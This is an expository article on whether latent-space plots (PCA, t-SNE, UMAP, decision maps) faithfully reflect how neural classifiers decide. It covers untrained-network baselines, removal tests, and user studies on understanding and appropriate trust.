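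An untrained network also separates some classes more than others. In *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025), a t-SNE plot of an untrained digit network already set the 0s and 6s somewhat apart, while the 4s, 7s and 9s formed one dense cloud. The plot shows the weights the network effectively applies to each input rather than latent vectors, but latent vectors probably follow a similar pattern. A 0 plotted among other 0s is therefore weaker evidence of what the network learned than a 7 that training has separated from the 9s.

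One untrained network may be unusual, so it is better to use several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for chance findings. In the paper's test for neural networks, if m of B untrained networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

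p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If 20 untrained networks all score lower than the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the 20 match its score, p is 4/21, or 0.19, which is weak evidence that training made a difference.

The paper applies the test to the language model BERT, using simple classifiers that predict a film review's sentiment from each hidden layer. These classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers that used 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words.

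For a single prediction, an engineer can list the input image's nearest neighbours in the trained network and in several untrained ones. Neighbours that appear in both probably reflect visual similarity, while those that appear only after training are more likely to reflect something the network learned, although the predicted label may not depend on it.

### Removing what the plot leaves out

A more direct test removes everything the plot doesn't show and checks whether the label survives. The engineer takes the input's latent vector h and the average latent vector m, keeps the difference between them along the plotted directions, and sets the rest to the average. For one plotted direction u of length 1, the result is

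h′ = m + ((h − m) · u) u

With two perpendicular directions, the second adds another term of the same form. The engineer then runs the last layer on h′.

Suppose the average vector in the example network is (1, 1, 1), and the plot shows only the axis between A and B, which runs along (2, −1, 0). The example differs from the average by (0.5, 0, 3). Along the plotted axis, this difference is (0.4, −0.2, 0), so the vector becomes (1.4, 0.8, 1). The table compares this with other plots of the same input:

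| What the plot keeps | Vector | Logits of A, B, C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1.5, 1, 4) | 7, 5, 8 | C |
| Axis between A and B | (1.4, 0.8, 1) | 3.8, 1.8, 2 | A |
| First two units | (1.5, 1, 1) | 4, 2, 2 | A |
| Plane of the three classes | (0.78, −0.44, 2.56) | 4.11, 2.11, 5.11 | C |
| Nothing | (1, 1, 1) | 3, 2, 2 | A |

The A–B axis fails the test because it leaves out the large third value that produced the label C. The plane that is exact for three classes passes because it preserves the original differences between the logits.

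The last row shows that an input can pass too easily. The average vector has the label A, so some inputs with that label would keep it even if the plot were blank. For example, the input (2.5, 1, 4) becomes (2.2, 0.4, 1) on the A–B axis and is still labelled A. But A's lead over C grows from 1 to 3.4, so the plot makes a close decision look safe. Engineers should therefore compare the logits as well as the labels. They should also compare the share of inputs that pass with the share that would pass on a blank plot.

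The choice of replacement matters too. In the table, the plane's vector has a second value of −0.44, which a unit that turns negative numbers into zero cannot produce. The last layer's output is still meaningful because that layer is linear, but at an earlier layer, the remaining steps might produce odd results from such a vector. Filling in the missing part with values from many real inputs and averaging the results reduces this problem.

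t-SNE and UMAP have no plotted directions to keep. An engineer can use an inverse projection to assign a vector to the dot's position and run the classifier on that, which is what data consistency measures for decision maps. A failure may then be the fault of the inverse projection instead of the plot.

### Features that matter but hardly show

PCA plots the directions in which the latent vectors vary most, so it fails the removal test whenever the label depends on something that varies little. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) deliberately created this situation in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks answered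 both perfectly on new lists.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard answer for only about 5%. The PCA plot showed two clusters, one for each possible easy answer, and no visible trace of the hard answer. A viewer would have concluded that the network did something very simple.

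The removal test revealed the omission. When the team kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its answers to the hard question improved only when the team kept at least four components. t-SNE did somewhat better when there was one easy question, but as the team added more easy questions, the hard answer became difficult to see in the t-SNE plots too.

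The hard answer accounted for only a small share of the variance, but it was no less important to the output. The team could reverse either answer for every input, without affecting the other, by shifting the latent vectors along that answer's direction. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller shift. The easy answer dominated the plot but needed less training, since a linear classifier could already read it from an untrained network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy.

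Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning, since networks usually learn simple features first. Training on the complex feature first reduced the imbalance. A network can also represent a complex feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

Simple features don't always dominate, so engineers can't just correct for them. When the team trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it most slowly. All these networks gave several answers at once instead of choosing one label, so the percentages don't apply to an ordinary classifier. But in an ordinary classifier too, how much a feature spreads the dots is a poor measure of how much it affects the output.

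### Plots that work only on familiar inputs

A simplified representation can pass the removal test on familiar data and fail it on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The task was to complete sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

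The network finds the matching bracket by comparing vectors that represent the brackets. The team kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most, as a plot would, and ran the rest of the network as before. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the four directions would have underestimated what the network could do.

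A simplified version can also misrepresent the network by outperforming it. When the team forced the network to consult only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on sequences with deeper nesting, but it didn't make the same mistakes.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go programs than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. For these predictions, simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, so the problem doesn't arise with every kind of new input.

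These experiments used small transformers and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how often plots of image classifiers fail in this way. But they show that a good average result on familiar test images doesn't guarantee that the plot reflects how the network classified an unusual one. If the input to be explained is a blurred photograph, the removal test should use blurred photographs, especially the input itself.

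### Findings that change with the projection

Differences between a plot and the network's computation also matter when researchers draw scientific conclusions from latent space. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 818 brain scans of healthy people, people with Alzheimer's disease and people with mild cognitive impairment. They used four methods to project the latent vectors from three layers onto three coordinates. They then counted the brain regions, out of 116, whose link to each coordinate separated the groups better than chance, even with a cautious allowance for error.

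| Projection | Healthy or Alzheimer's | Healthy or mild impairment |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0 to 116 regions | 0 |
| PLS | 116 | 116 |
| t-SNE | 53 to 74 | 1 to 11 |
| UMAP | 68 to 83 | At most 3 |

For mild impairment, the number of regions linked to the coordinates ranges from none to all, depending on the projection. Partial least squares found every region every time because it uses the diagnoses to choose its directions, and Gorriz and colleagues attribute its apparent success to overfitting. For Alzheimer's, the first two PCA coordinates were linked to all 116 regions at every layer, while the third was linked to three at most.

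The number of regions also depended on the layer. When the team compared healthy people with those whose impairment later became Alzheimer's, UMAP produced 45 to 56 regions at the second layer and 12 to 17 at the third.

The team concludes that t-SNE and UMAP are better than PCA at picking up subtle differences. But a higher count of brain regions isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows how many the autoencoder relied on. Individual t-SNE coordinates are also hard to interpret, because rotating the map doesn't change how well it fits the data. A quarter turn would swap the horizontal and vertical coordinates, along with any brain regions linked to them.

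This study used an autoencoder, which makes no diagnosis, so it can't show whether a plot matches a classifier's decisions. It does show that a finding from one projection of one layer may not hold for a different projection or layer. The team warns that patterns can look meaningful on a t-SNE plot but fail a stricter test.

### Plots as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers would reply that a plot doesn't have to be faithful if it is used only to decide what to investigate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this defence and exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. The house-number study is a good example of this use, because Rauber and colleagues tested the ideas they got from their plots by editing the images and training again.

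This defence works only if someone carries out the test, using something other than the same plot. The 9 in the earlier example lay beside a cluster of dark 2s, apparently because of a dark border at its right edge. An engineer could erase the border and run the network again, then add a similar border to other 9s. If the network's labels didn't change in either case, the border would not be the explanation. The engineer should also report how many projections, layers and settings they tried before finding the plot that suggested the idea, because anyone who makes enough plots will find a striking pattern by chance.

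Even a successful test confirms only one cause. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to test with tools such as PCA and clustering, so they keep finding the features that are easiest to see. A strong change to one feature can also hide the effect of others. Erasing the border might turn the 2 back into a 9 even if the shape of the digit had contributed just as much to the error.

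The defence also depends on who sees the plot. An engineer can edit the image, rerun the network and discard a bad idea, but a patient who sees a plot beside a diagnosis usually can't, and will probably take the plot as the reason for the diagnosis. A plot meant for patients therefore has to pass these tests before they see it.

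## Whether people understand the plots

Even a plot that agrees with the classifier explains a label only if the viewer draws the right conclusions from it. Asking people whether they understand is simple but unreliable. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people believe they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. Researchers therefore distinguish felt understanding, which they measure with ratings, from demonstrated understanding, which they measure with tasks that have right and wrong answers.

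### Tasks that test understanding

In a forward simulation test, people predict a classifier's output. They usually train first on inputs shown with explanations and the classifier's labels. They then see new inputs with explanations but no labels, and researchers count how many predictions match the classifier's output, so if the classifier mistakes a 9 for a 7, the right answer is 7.

Photographs can make this test too easy. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, someone who ignores the explanation and names the object in each photograph will match the classifier 90 times. If the researchers instead choose 50 photographs the classifier gets right and 50 it gets wrong, the same strategy scores 50%. A clearly higher score then shows that the person has learned something about the classifier.

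Latent-space plots can also give the label away. When a dot is surrounded by C's, people can predict C from the colour of its neighbours without knowing what the network responds to. A stricter test would let people study the plot, then ask them to predict the label of a new image without showing them its dot.

In another task, people work out what would have to change for the classifier to give a different label. Someone might answer that the classifier would label a particular 7 as a 9 if its top bar curled into a loop. Researchers can check this by editing the image and running the classifier again.

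People also need to recognise what an explanation leaves out. Researchers test this with statements that can't be judged from the explanation, so the right answer is "cannot infer". Suppose a decision map of the small example network holds the third unit at 4 and shows the example input at (1.5, 1), in C's region. A reader can correctly conclude that raising the first unit to 2.5 would change the label to A. But the map can't show whether the first two units mattered most for the label, because it never varies the third unit, which is what put C ahead.

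### Sixteen computer scientists and two plots

Vanbrabant and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of LAPEX, their tool for decoding positions in a proxy latent space, and a static t-SNE plot. They tested 16 researchers from the team's own institute with backgrounds in computer science, 13 of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each person used both versions, one with handwritten digits and the other with clothing, and the team balanced the order. Participants had up to five minutes for each task and thought aloud as they worked. Sessions lasted 98 minutes on average.

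| Task | Digits | Clothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the border between two classes and explain it | 1 and 7 | Coat and pullover | No significant difference |
| Find out how to change an image's label | 7 to 9 | Coat to bag | 63% with the static plot, 90% with LAPEX |
| Rank three pairs of classes by similarity | For example, 4 and 9 | For example, dress and shirt | No significant difference |
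| Decide which of three regions to trust | Three marked regions | Three marked regions | Nine people moved a region without data up their ranking |

The label-changing task produced the clearest result. The team gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if incorrect. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 points, which is equivalent to four or five of the 16 people going from a wrong answer to a right one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.52, so the true gain could be tiny or large.

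The study was also too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. With 16 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, and the observed difference was 0.63. The difference was still statistically significant, but in a study this small, moderate effects tend to reach significance only when chance exaggerates them, so the gain from 63% to 90% is probably an overestimate.

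It is also unclear how well the task measures understanding of the classifier. LAPEX's slider shows a 7 turning into a 9, so users can largely see the answer in the images. Someone who had never seen the classifier could also guess that a 7 needs a closed loop to become a 9. Such guesses may explain how people reached 63% with a static plot, which shows no intermediate images.

### Confidence without better answers

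The team reports no significant difference in scores on the border task in its results section, but its guidelines for developers state that participants did better with the static plot. Any such advantage may be due to chance.

Among the eight people who used LAPEX first, however, median confidence in their border answers was lower with LAPEX (4 on a five-point scale) than with the static plot (5). Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute this to the clearer clusters in t-SNE, which they warn can make people overconfident. Practitioners make a similar mistake when they read too much into the gaps on t-SNE maps.

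The task relied on the plot showing a border. One participant "expected to see an explicit line between the two classes" but found a third class in between. The classifier may still have a direct border between them in a part of the space that the plot doesn't show. A neat line between two t-SNE clusters can be just as misleading.

The similarity task gave 0.25 points for each pair of rankings in the right order, plus 0.25 if the whole order was right. The median score was 0.75 for clothing but only 0.375 for digits. The six possible orders of three items score 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 under these rules. Their median is also 0.375, so the typical participant ranked the digit pairs no better than chance.

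Vanbrabant and colleagues suggest that the clothing was easier because its classes look more distinct. If so, people may have relied more on what they knew about clothes than on the plot. For example, they could tell without the plot that a coat is more like a pullover than a dress is like trousers.

### Three differences at once

The two versions differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what helped. The static version used t-SNE to plot the classifier's output layer, while LAPEX plotted the latent space of a separate autoencoder without t-SNE. Only LAPEX let people generate new images, and it showed reconstructions where the static version showed the original images.

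Vanbrabant and colleagues argue that these differences go together because t-SNE can't turn a position back into an image. That is a fair reason to compare the two tools as they are, but it doesn't show that interaction caused the gain. Giving some people the autoencoder's plot without the slider and grid would have separated the effect of interaction from the effects of the latent space and the projection.

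The choice to plot the output layer matters most here, because that layer keeps little detail within each class. A plot of it should make borders look clear but give few hints about which features to change. Plotting an earlier layer might have narrowed the gap on the label-changing task without any interaction.

Participants' ratings barely reflected the gain. The team used three standard questionnaires, scored from 0 to 1:

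| Questionnaire | Static plot, median | LAPEX, median |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for explaining causes | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Trust in the explanation | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Average confidence across the tasks was 3.9 out of 5 with the static plot and 3.8 with LAPEX. The two versions would seem about equally useful from these figures alone.

The ratings also depended on what people had seen before. The eight people who began with LAPEX became less confident that the explanation tool worked well when they moved to the static plot, and several complained about missing the morphing images. But they were more confident in their own answers about the border when they used the static plot.

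### Trusting a region without data

For the trust task, the facilitator pointed out three regions and asked participants where they trusted the classifier's predictions. The regions had meaningless names to avoid suggesting a ranking. "Arenaria" contained a single, unambiguous class, "Soricida" contained overlapping classes, and "Pilea" lay outside the data. Pilea was blank on the static plot, but in LAPEX the grid filled it with decoded images and coloured it by the classifier's labels.

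Nine of the 16 people ranked Pilea higher with LAPEX than with the static plot. Five moved it above the region of overlapping classes, and four above the region with one clear class. One participant said that "the latent grid helped reduce the uncertainty" about the empty space. But a softmax classifier's confidence is unreliable so far from its training data, so the grid made people feel more certain without good reason.

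Distrusting the region where classes overlap is sensible, since classifiers often make mistakes there. Ranking the empty region above it is harder to justify, because the empty region has no real examples by which to judge the predictions. Ranking the empty region above the one with a clear class is harder still to justify. The comparison is imperfect because each participant had switched between digits and clothing, so the regions in the two versions were different.

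LAPEX users could open a tooltip to read that the grid's images were generated. Vanbrabant and colleagues found that participants still treated real and generated images alike and relied on the predicted label and its confidence, so a warning in a tooltip is evidently not enough.

Some of the help text may have made matters worse, because it gave users incorrect instructions for reading the plots. It said that a dot's position reflects the image's features "as understood by the model", but in LAPEX the positions come from the autoencoder, not the classifier. It also said that dots far apart represent dissimilar images, but t-SNE doesn't support that reading of distance. It suggested that the outlines around the classes could help people understand the decision boundaries, although the paper states that the outlines are not decision boundaries.

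The team found no clear link between participants' AI expertise and how well they did on the tasks or how hard they found them. It advises against giving LAPEX in its current form to people without technical training.

### Mistaking two features for the most important ones

The best evidence on whether lay readers notice what a plot leaves out comes from a study of a different kind of plot. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read explanations of a model that used measurements such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a disease.

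One explanation was a decision surface, a plane coloured by the model's prediction for every combination of glucose and BMI. The other measurements stayed at that person's values, as the caption stated. Participants also saw a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance, a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction, and the model itself, as either an equation or a decision tree. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them.

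| Explanation | Correct on what it states | Correct on what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | About 20% |
| Change that alters the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

Xuan and colleagues show the second set of results in a chart and give only the 39% as a number. Their regression coefficients give approximate values for the rest. For the sentence describing a change, the odds of a correct answer were 39 to 61, or 0.64. The coefficient for the decision surface is 0.69 lower, which halves the odds to 0.32, or 24%. The same calculation reproduces the published percentages for what each explanation states, so the 24% estimate should be close.

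For the decision surface, the statement that couldn't be settled was that BMI and glucose were the two most influential of the seven measurements. The team had picked these two at random from the measurements the model used, so the plot didn't show how they ranked. About a quarter of the participants recognized that the statement couldn't be settled, fewer than the third expected from random guessing among the three answers.

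The test may partly explain this failure, because people tend to assume that a question has an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was right four times. But this assumption doesn't explain why they did better with some explanations than others. The sentence describing a change also named only two measurements, yet significantly more people recognised that it didn't establish their importance.

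The decision surface was also the explanation people found easiest to understand. They rated it 2.3 points easier than the model itself on a seven-point scale. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most likely to mislead them. This pattern is worth testing further but isn't yet established, because the study compared only four explanations, which also differed in format and content.

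People who misread the importance chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who recognised what was missing. For the decision surface, the team found no significant difference in confidence between the two groups, so confidence didn't indicate who had understood the surface's limits.

Participants who better understood what the explanations stated were no less likely to read too much into them. More educated participants did better on both counts, but neither knowledge of machine learning nor skill at reading ordinary graphs made a significant difference to recognising what was missing.

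This evidence applies only indirectly to latent-space plots. The surface was made by varying two named inputs of a simple, transparent model, whereas the axes of a latent-space plot usually have no names. Its readers therefore can't conclude that BMI matters most, but they may draw other unsupported conclusions, such as that an input deep inside a coloured region is safe from a change of label.

Decision maps are the plots most similar to these surfaces, but they are probably harder to read correctly. A decision surface leaves out the same information at every point, so one sentence in the caption can describe what is missing. On a decision map, the inverse projection sets all the hidden values, and they can change from pixel to pixel.

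### How wrong an explanation can be before it stops helping

The explanations in that study were accurate, but a latent-space plot often shows some of an input's neighbours wrongly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test whether a partly wrong explanation still helps, with heatmaps instead of latent-space plots.

They showed 200 people curves of 200 time points. Each curve was a random walk with a 30-point peak or valley added somewhere along it. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made it hard to find the one that determined the class, but a heatmap highlighted where to look. Because the AI was simulated, the team knew exactly what a correct explanation was. Abstract curves also kept participants from relying on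 what they already knew, as they could with digits or clothing.

The team made the heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, 21 of the 30 highlighted points were in the deciding region and 9 were irrelevant points next to it. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

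| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly as correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, but hardly at all from 70% to 55%, when accuracy was already close to chance. Baer and colleagues see this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which a heatmap no longer helps.

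The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so it remains open whether small errors in an explanation matter to people. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Individual scores varied more than the team had planned for, so reliably detecting a difference of 6.6 points would take about 125 people per group instead of 51.

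The average scores combine two groups, people who worked out the rule and people who didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, a score that someone guessing would reach about six times in a thousand. Many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Making the heatmaps less correct mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

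Not everyone who scored high could explain the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, and others may have found a successful way to use the heatmap without knowing why it worked. Forward simulation alone therefore doesn't show whether a person understands.

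Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve. The equivalent for a latent-space plot would be saying that an image is a 7 because its dot lies among the 7s.

Participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although participants as a group performed barely better than chance. Ratings were moderately related to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct and mostly unrelated otherwise, so they were least informative when the explanations were faulty and a warning would have been most useful.

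These percentages can't be applied to latent-space plots, because a heatmap that covers 70% of the right region isn't comparable to a map with a trustworthiness of 0.7 or one that shows 70% of the right neighbours. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the poorer heatmaps were useless or distracting. It does show that a faithfulness score can't replace a test with people, since more than half the participants made fewer than 16 correct predictions even with perfect heatmaps.

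### Ratings from people who work with latent spaces

Other studies of latent-space tools have relied on what users report about themselves. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) let 14 people rearrange a scatterplot of a network's latent vectors during training. Participants could drag single dots or whole classes, and the next round of training rewarded the network for moving its latent vectors towards the new arrangement. The study used two networks, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one that classified physical activities from wearable sensors.

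Participants rated the statement "I fully understand the visualization of my model" from 0 to 100. Their ratings were divided, and those who had improved their network tended to report more understanding. The plot was no easier to understand for someone whose network had improved, so people seem to have judged their understanding by their results.

A better network was weak evidence that a participant had understood the plots. Some participants pushed similar classes apart, others pulled them together, and one deliberately tried the opposite of an earlier approach. Geissler and colleagues report that even the worst runs could beat ordinary training. If opposite readings of a plot can both improve the network, the improvement doesn't show which reading was right.

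The comments were mixed too. One participant said the network was "not so much a black box anymore", but also said of using the tool, "I'm obviously doing something wrong." When asked whether the system had biased them, participants rated their agreement at only 23 out of 100 on average. But people can't easily notice their own biases, and the team warns that users were sometimes imposing their own ideas about the classes on the network.

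LatentVerse, a tool for examining latent vectors from medical data, combines plots with numerical scores and a summary written by a language model. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to try the tool and treated their answers as feedback on the design, not as measurements. The participants found it useful, and the two who filled in the rating scale were confident in their conclusions.

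Their doubts are more informative than their ratings. They couldn't trace a finding back to the individual samples behind it, and one noted that the reports required some trust that the tool was right. Another wasn't sure whether the groups on a plot were clusters found by a program or classes from the labels. Mistaking one for the other could reverse a reader's conclusion, because well-separated classes suggest that the latent vectors reflect the labels, but a clustering program can find well-separated groups that have nothing to do with the labels.

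Alafrange and colleagues have since changed the tool so that it distinguishes clusters from classes, shows how it computed each score, and lets users export results for individual samples. Their paper reports no test of whether these changes prevent the confusion.

### The missing tests

Very few controlled tests have examined whether latent-space plots help people understand a classifier. Baer and colleagues point out that researchers evaluate explanations mostly with computed scores and seldom with people. The t-viSNE test compared two tools with 28 people, but its questions were about the data, not a classifier's decisions. The 59 people who described ClaDec's decoded images didn't have to predict any labels. The LAPEX study, with 16 computer scientists, is one of the few that come close to a controlled test of understanding. Vanbrabant and colleagues cite You, Chen and Zhao (2025), who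 added explanations written by a language model to a t-SNE plot of a CIFAR-10 classifier for people without technical training.

A better test could give one group a latent-space plot, a second group a list of the most similar training images, and a third group only examples of the classifier's labels. Everyone would then predict the classifier's labels for new images without seeing those images' dots on the plot. The classifier would be wrong about half of the new images. Asking people to judge a few statements that the plot can't settle would show whether they were reading too much into it.

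The most important comparison is with a group that sees no explanation. In the LAPEX study, people scored 63% on the label-changing task with a static plot, but it is unknown how many would have given the same answers without one.

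## Whether the plots lead people to trust the right predictions

Someone who sees a label and a plot still has to decide whether to act on the label, and extra trust in a wrong label can do a lot of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

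### Counting good and bad decisions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, measure trust by what people do with each label:

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| Person doesn't follow it | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and gets 70 right. The table gives invented results for one person shown no plot, a persuasive plot or an informative plot.

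| | Right labels followed (of 70) | Wrong labels followed (of 30) | Appropriate trust | Overtrust | Undertrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 56 | 12 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Persuasive plot | 68 | 27 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Informative plot | 66 | 6 | 90% | 6% | 4% |

Without a plot, the person follows 56 right labels and rejects 18 wrong ones, which makes 74 good decisions. With the persuasive plot, the person follows 95 labels instead of 68, and a questionnaire would probably record more trust. However, the person makes only 71 good decisions. With the informative plot, the person follows only 72 labels but makes 90 good decisions.

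These rates need a baseline, because someone who followed every label without looking would score 70%. They also depend on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier were right 97% of the time, a person who followed every label would have an overtrust rate of only 3%, despite missing every error. The share of wrong labels followed is therefore also worth reporting. It is 40% without a plot, 90% with the persuasive plot and 20% with the informative one.

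### Routes from an input to other classes

Yang and colleagues explain a label by showing training examples that are similar to the input. Their algorithm, "Escape Routes", looks for chains of similar examples that lead from the input to other classes:

1. Take the classifier's internal representation of the input and of every training example.
2. Link each of them to its nearest neighbours, typically eight, and record the length of each link.
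3. Find the shortest route along the links from the input to each example. Together, the routes form a tree with the input at its root.
4. Cut each route after the first example whose class differs from the input's predicted class.
5. Remove any examples that don't lead to another class.

Suppose the classifier labels a leaf as hazel. One route passes through two hazel leaves to a birch and then an oak. The algorithm keeps the hazels and the birch but removes the oak. Another route passes through three other hazels and ends there, so the algorithm removes all three, even if one of them is the input's nearest neighbour. The remaining leaves change gradually from the input to its competitors, much like the images along LAPEX's slider, except that every picture shows a real leaf.

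The team drew the remaining examples in three ways. The grid has a column for each class, with the input at the top left and the examples in each column sorted by the length of their route. The tree puts the input at the top and the other classes at the ends of the branches. The graph adds further links between neighbours and uses a layout program to place the leaves, so the input tends to end up in the centre and other classes at the edge. The graph looks most like a latent-space plot, but the program ignores the lengths of the links to make room for the pictures. A leaf's position therefore shows which other leaves it is linked to, but not how similar they are.

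### Thirty-three people and 7,128 decisions

The experiment used a linear support vector machine that sorted leaves into ten species with 71% accuracy, based on 14 measurements such as elongation. The algorithm treated leaves as similar when the classifier gave them similar outputs. Yang and colleagues chose leaves because most people can compare them but can't name the species without help.

The participants were 33 staff members of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, about half of whom analysed data at work or had a background in machine learning. For each leaf, they saw the classifier's label, decided whether to follow it, and rated how comfortable they were with the decision. They then learned whether the classifier had been right.

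Each of the 33 participants used all three layouts and a control version without examples, once with greyscale photographs and once with rose charts, which show the 14 measurements as petals of different lengths. In each of these eight conditions, participants judged 27 leaves after practising on four, for a total of 8 × 27 × 33 = 7,128 decisions. The classifier classified 20 of the 27 leaves correctly, so participants who always trusted it would have trusted appropriately 74% of the time.

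The team reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The paper gives one example value for each kind of comparison:

| Comparison | Measure | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or none | Appropriate trust | 0.84 | 0.58 to 1.11 |
| Examples or none | Overtrust | −1.01 | −1.66 to −0.42 |
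| Examples or none, photographs only | Undertrust | −0.41 | −0.58 to −0.22 |
| One layout or another, photographs only | Trust measures | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.45 |
| Photographs or charts | Appropriate trust | 1.90 | 1.60 to 2.20 |
| Photographs or charts | Overtrust | −1.63 | −1.88 to −1.40 |

The examples helped people reject wrong labels, and with photographs they also helped people accept right ones. According to Yang and colleagues, people with good explanations made almost no bad decisions, far fewer than the classifier did alone.

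Seeing photographs of similar leaves helped participants, but the layout of the photographs made little difference, although the interval doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Participants rated the grid as more helpful than the tree and the tree as more helpful than the graph, and one complained of having to "jump all over the map" to compare leaves. If layout also matters little with neural networks, a few rows of similar training images may help someone decide whether to accept a label almost as much as a latent-space plot can. But none of the three layouts was a projection, so the experiment doesn't test t-SNE or UMAP maps directly.

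Layout mattered more with the charts. The tree produced more appropriate trust than the grid, perhaps because its links compensated for charts that were hard to compare. Participants still found the grid easiest to understand. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people likewise found the decision surface easiest, but it didn't produce the most appropriate trust.

### Good decisions without understanding the classifier

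Photographs had a large advantage even though the charts were more faithful to the classifier. The charts showed exactly the measurements it used, whereas the photographs included details it never received. A photograph lets people compare the leaf with the examples and judge the species for themselves, so they can accept or reject the label without knowing how the classifier reached it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not have understood the classification process. An explanation can therefore lead people to trust the right predictions without helping them understand the classifier. Such an explanation may be enough for a botanist who only wants the right species, but it won't help when people can't judge the input by eye, as with a list of sensor readings, or when they need to know whether the classifier relies on something irrelevant.

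Participants in the chart sessions saw the leaf itself as a chart, as well as the explanation, so the comparison between photographs and charts does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Part of the difference must come from how hard it is to recognise a leaf from unnamed measurements.

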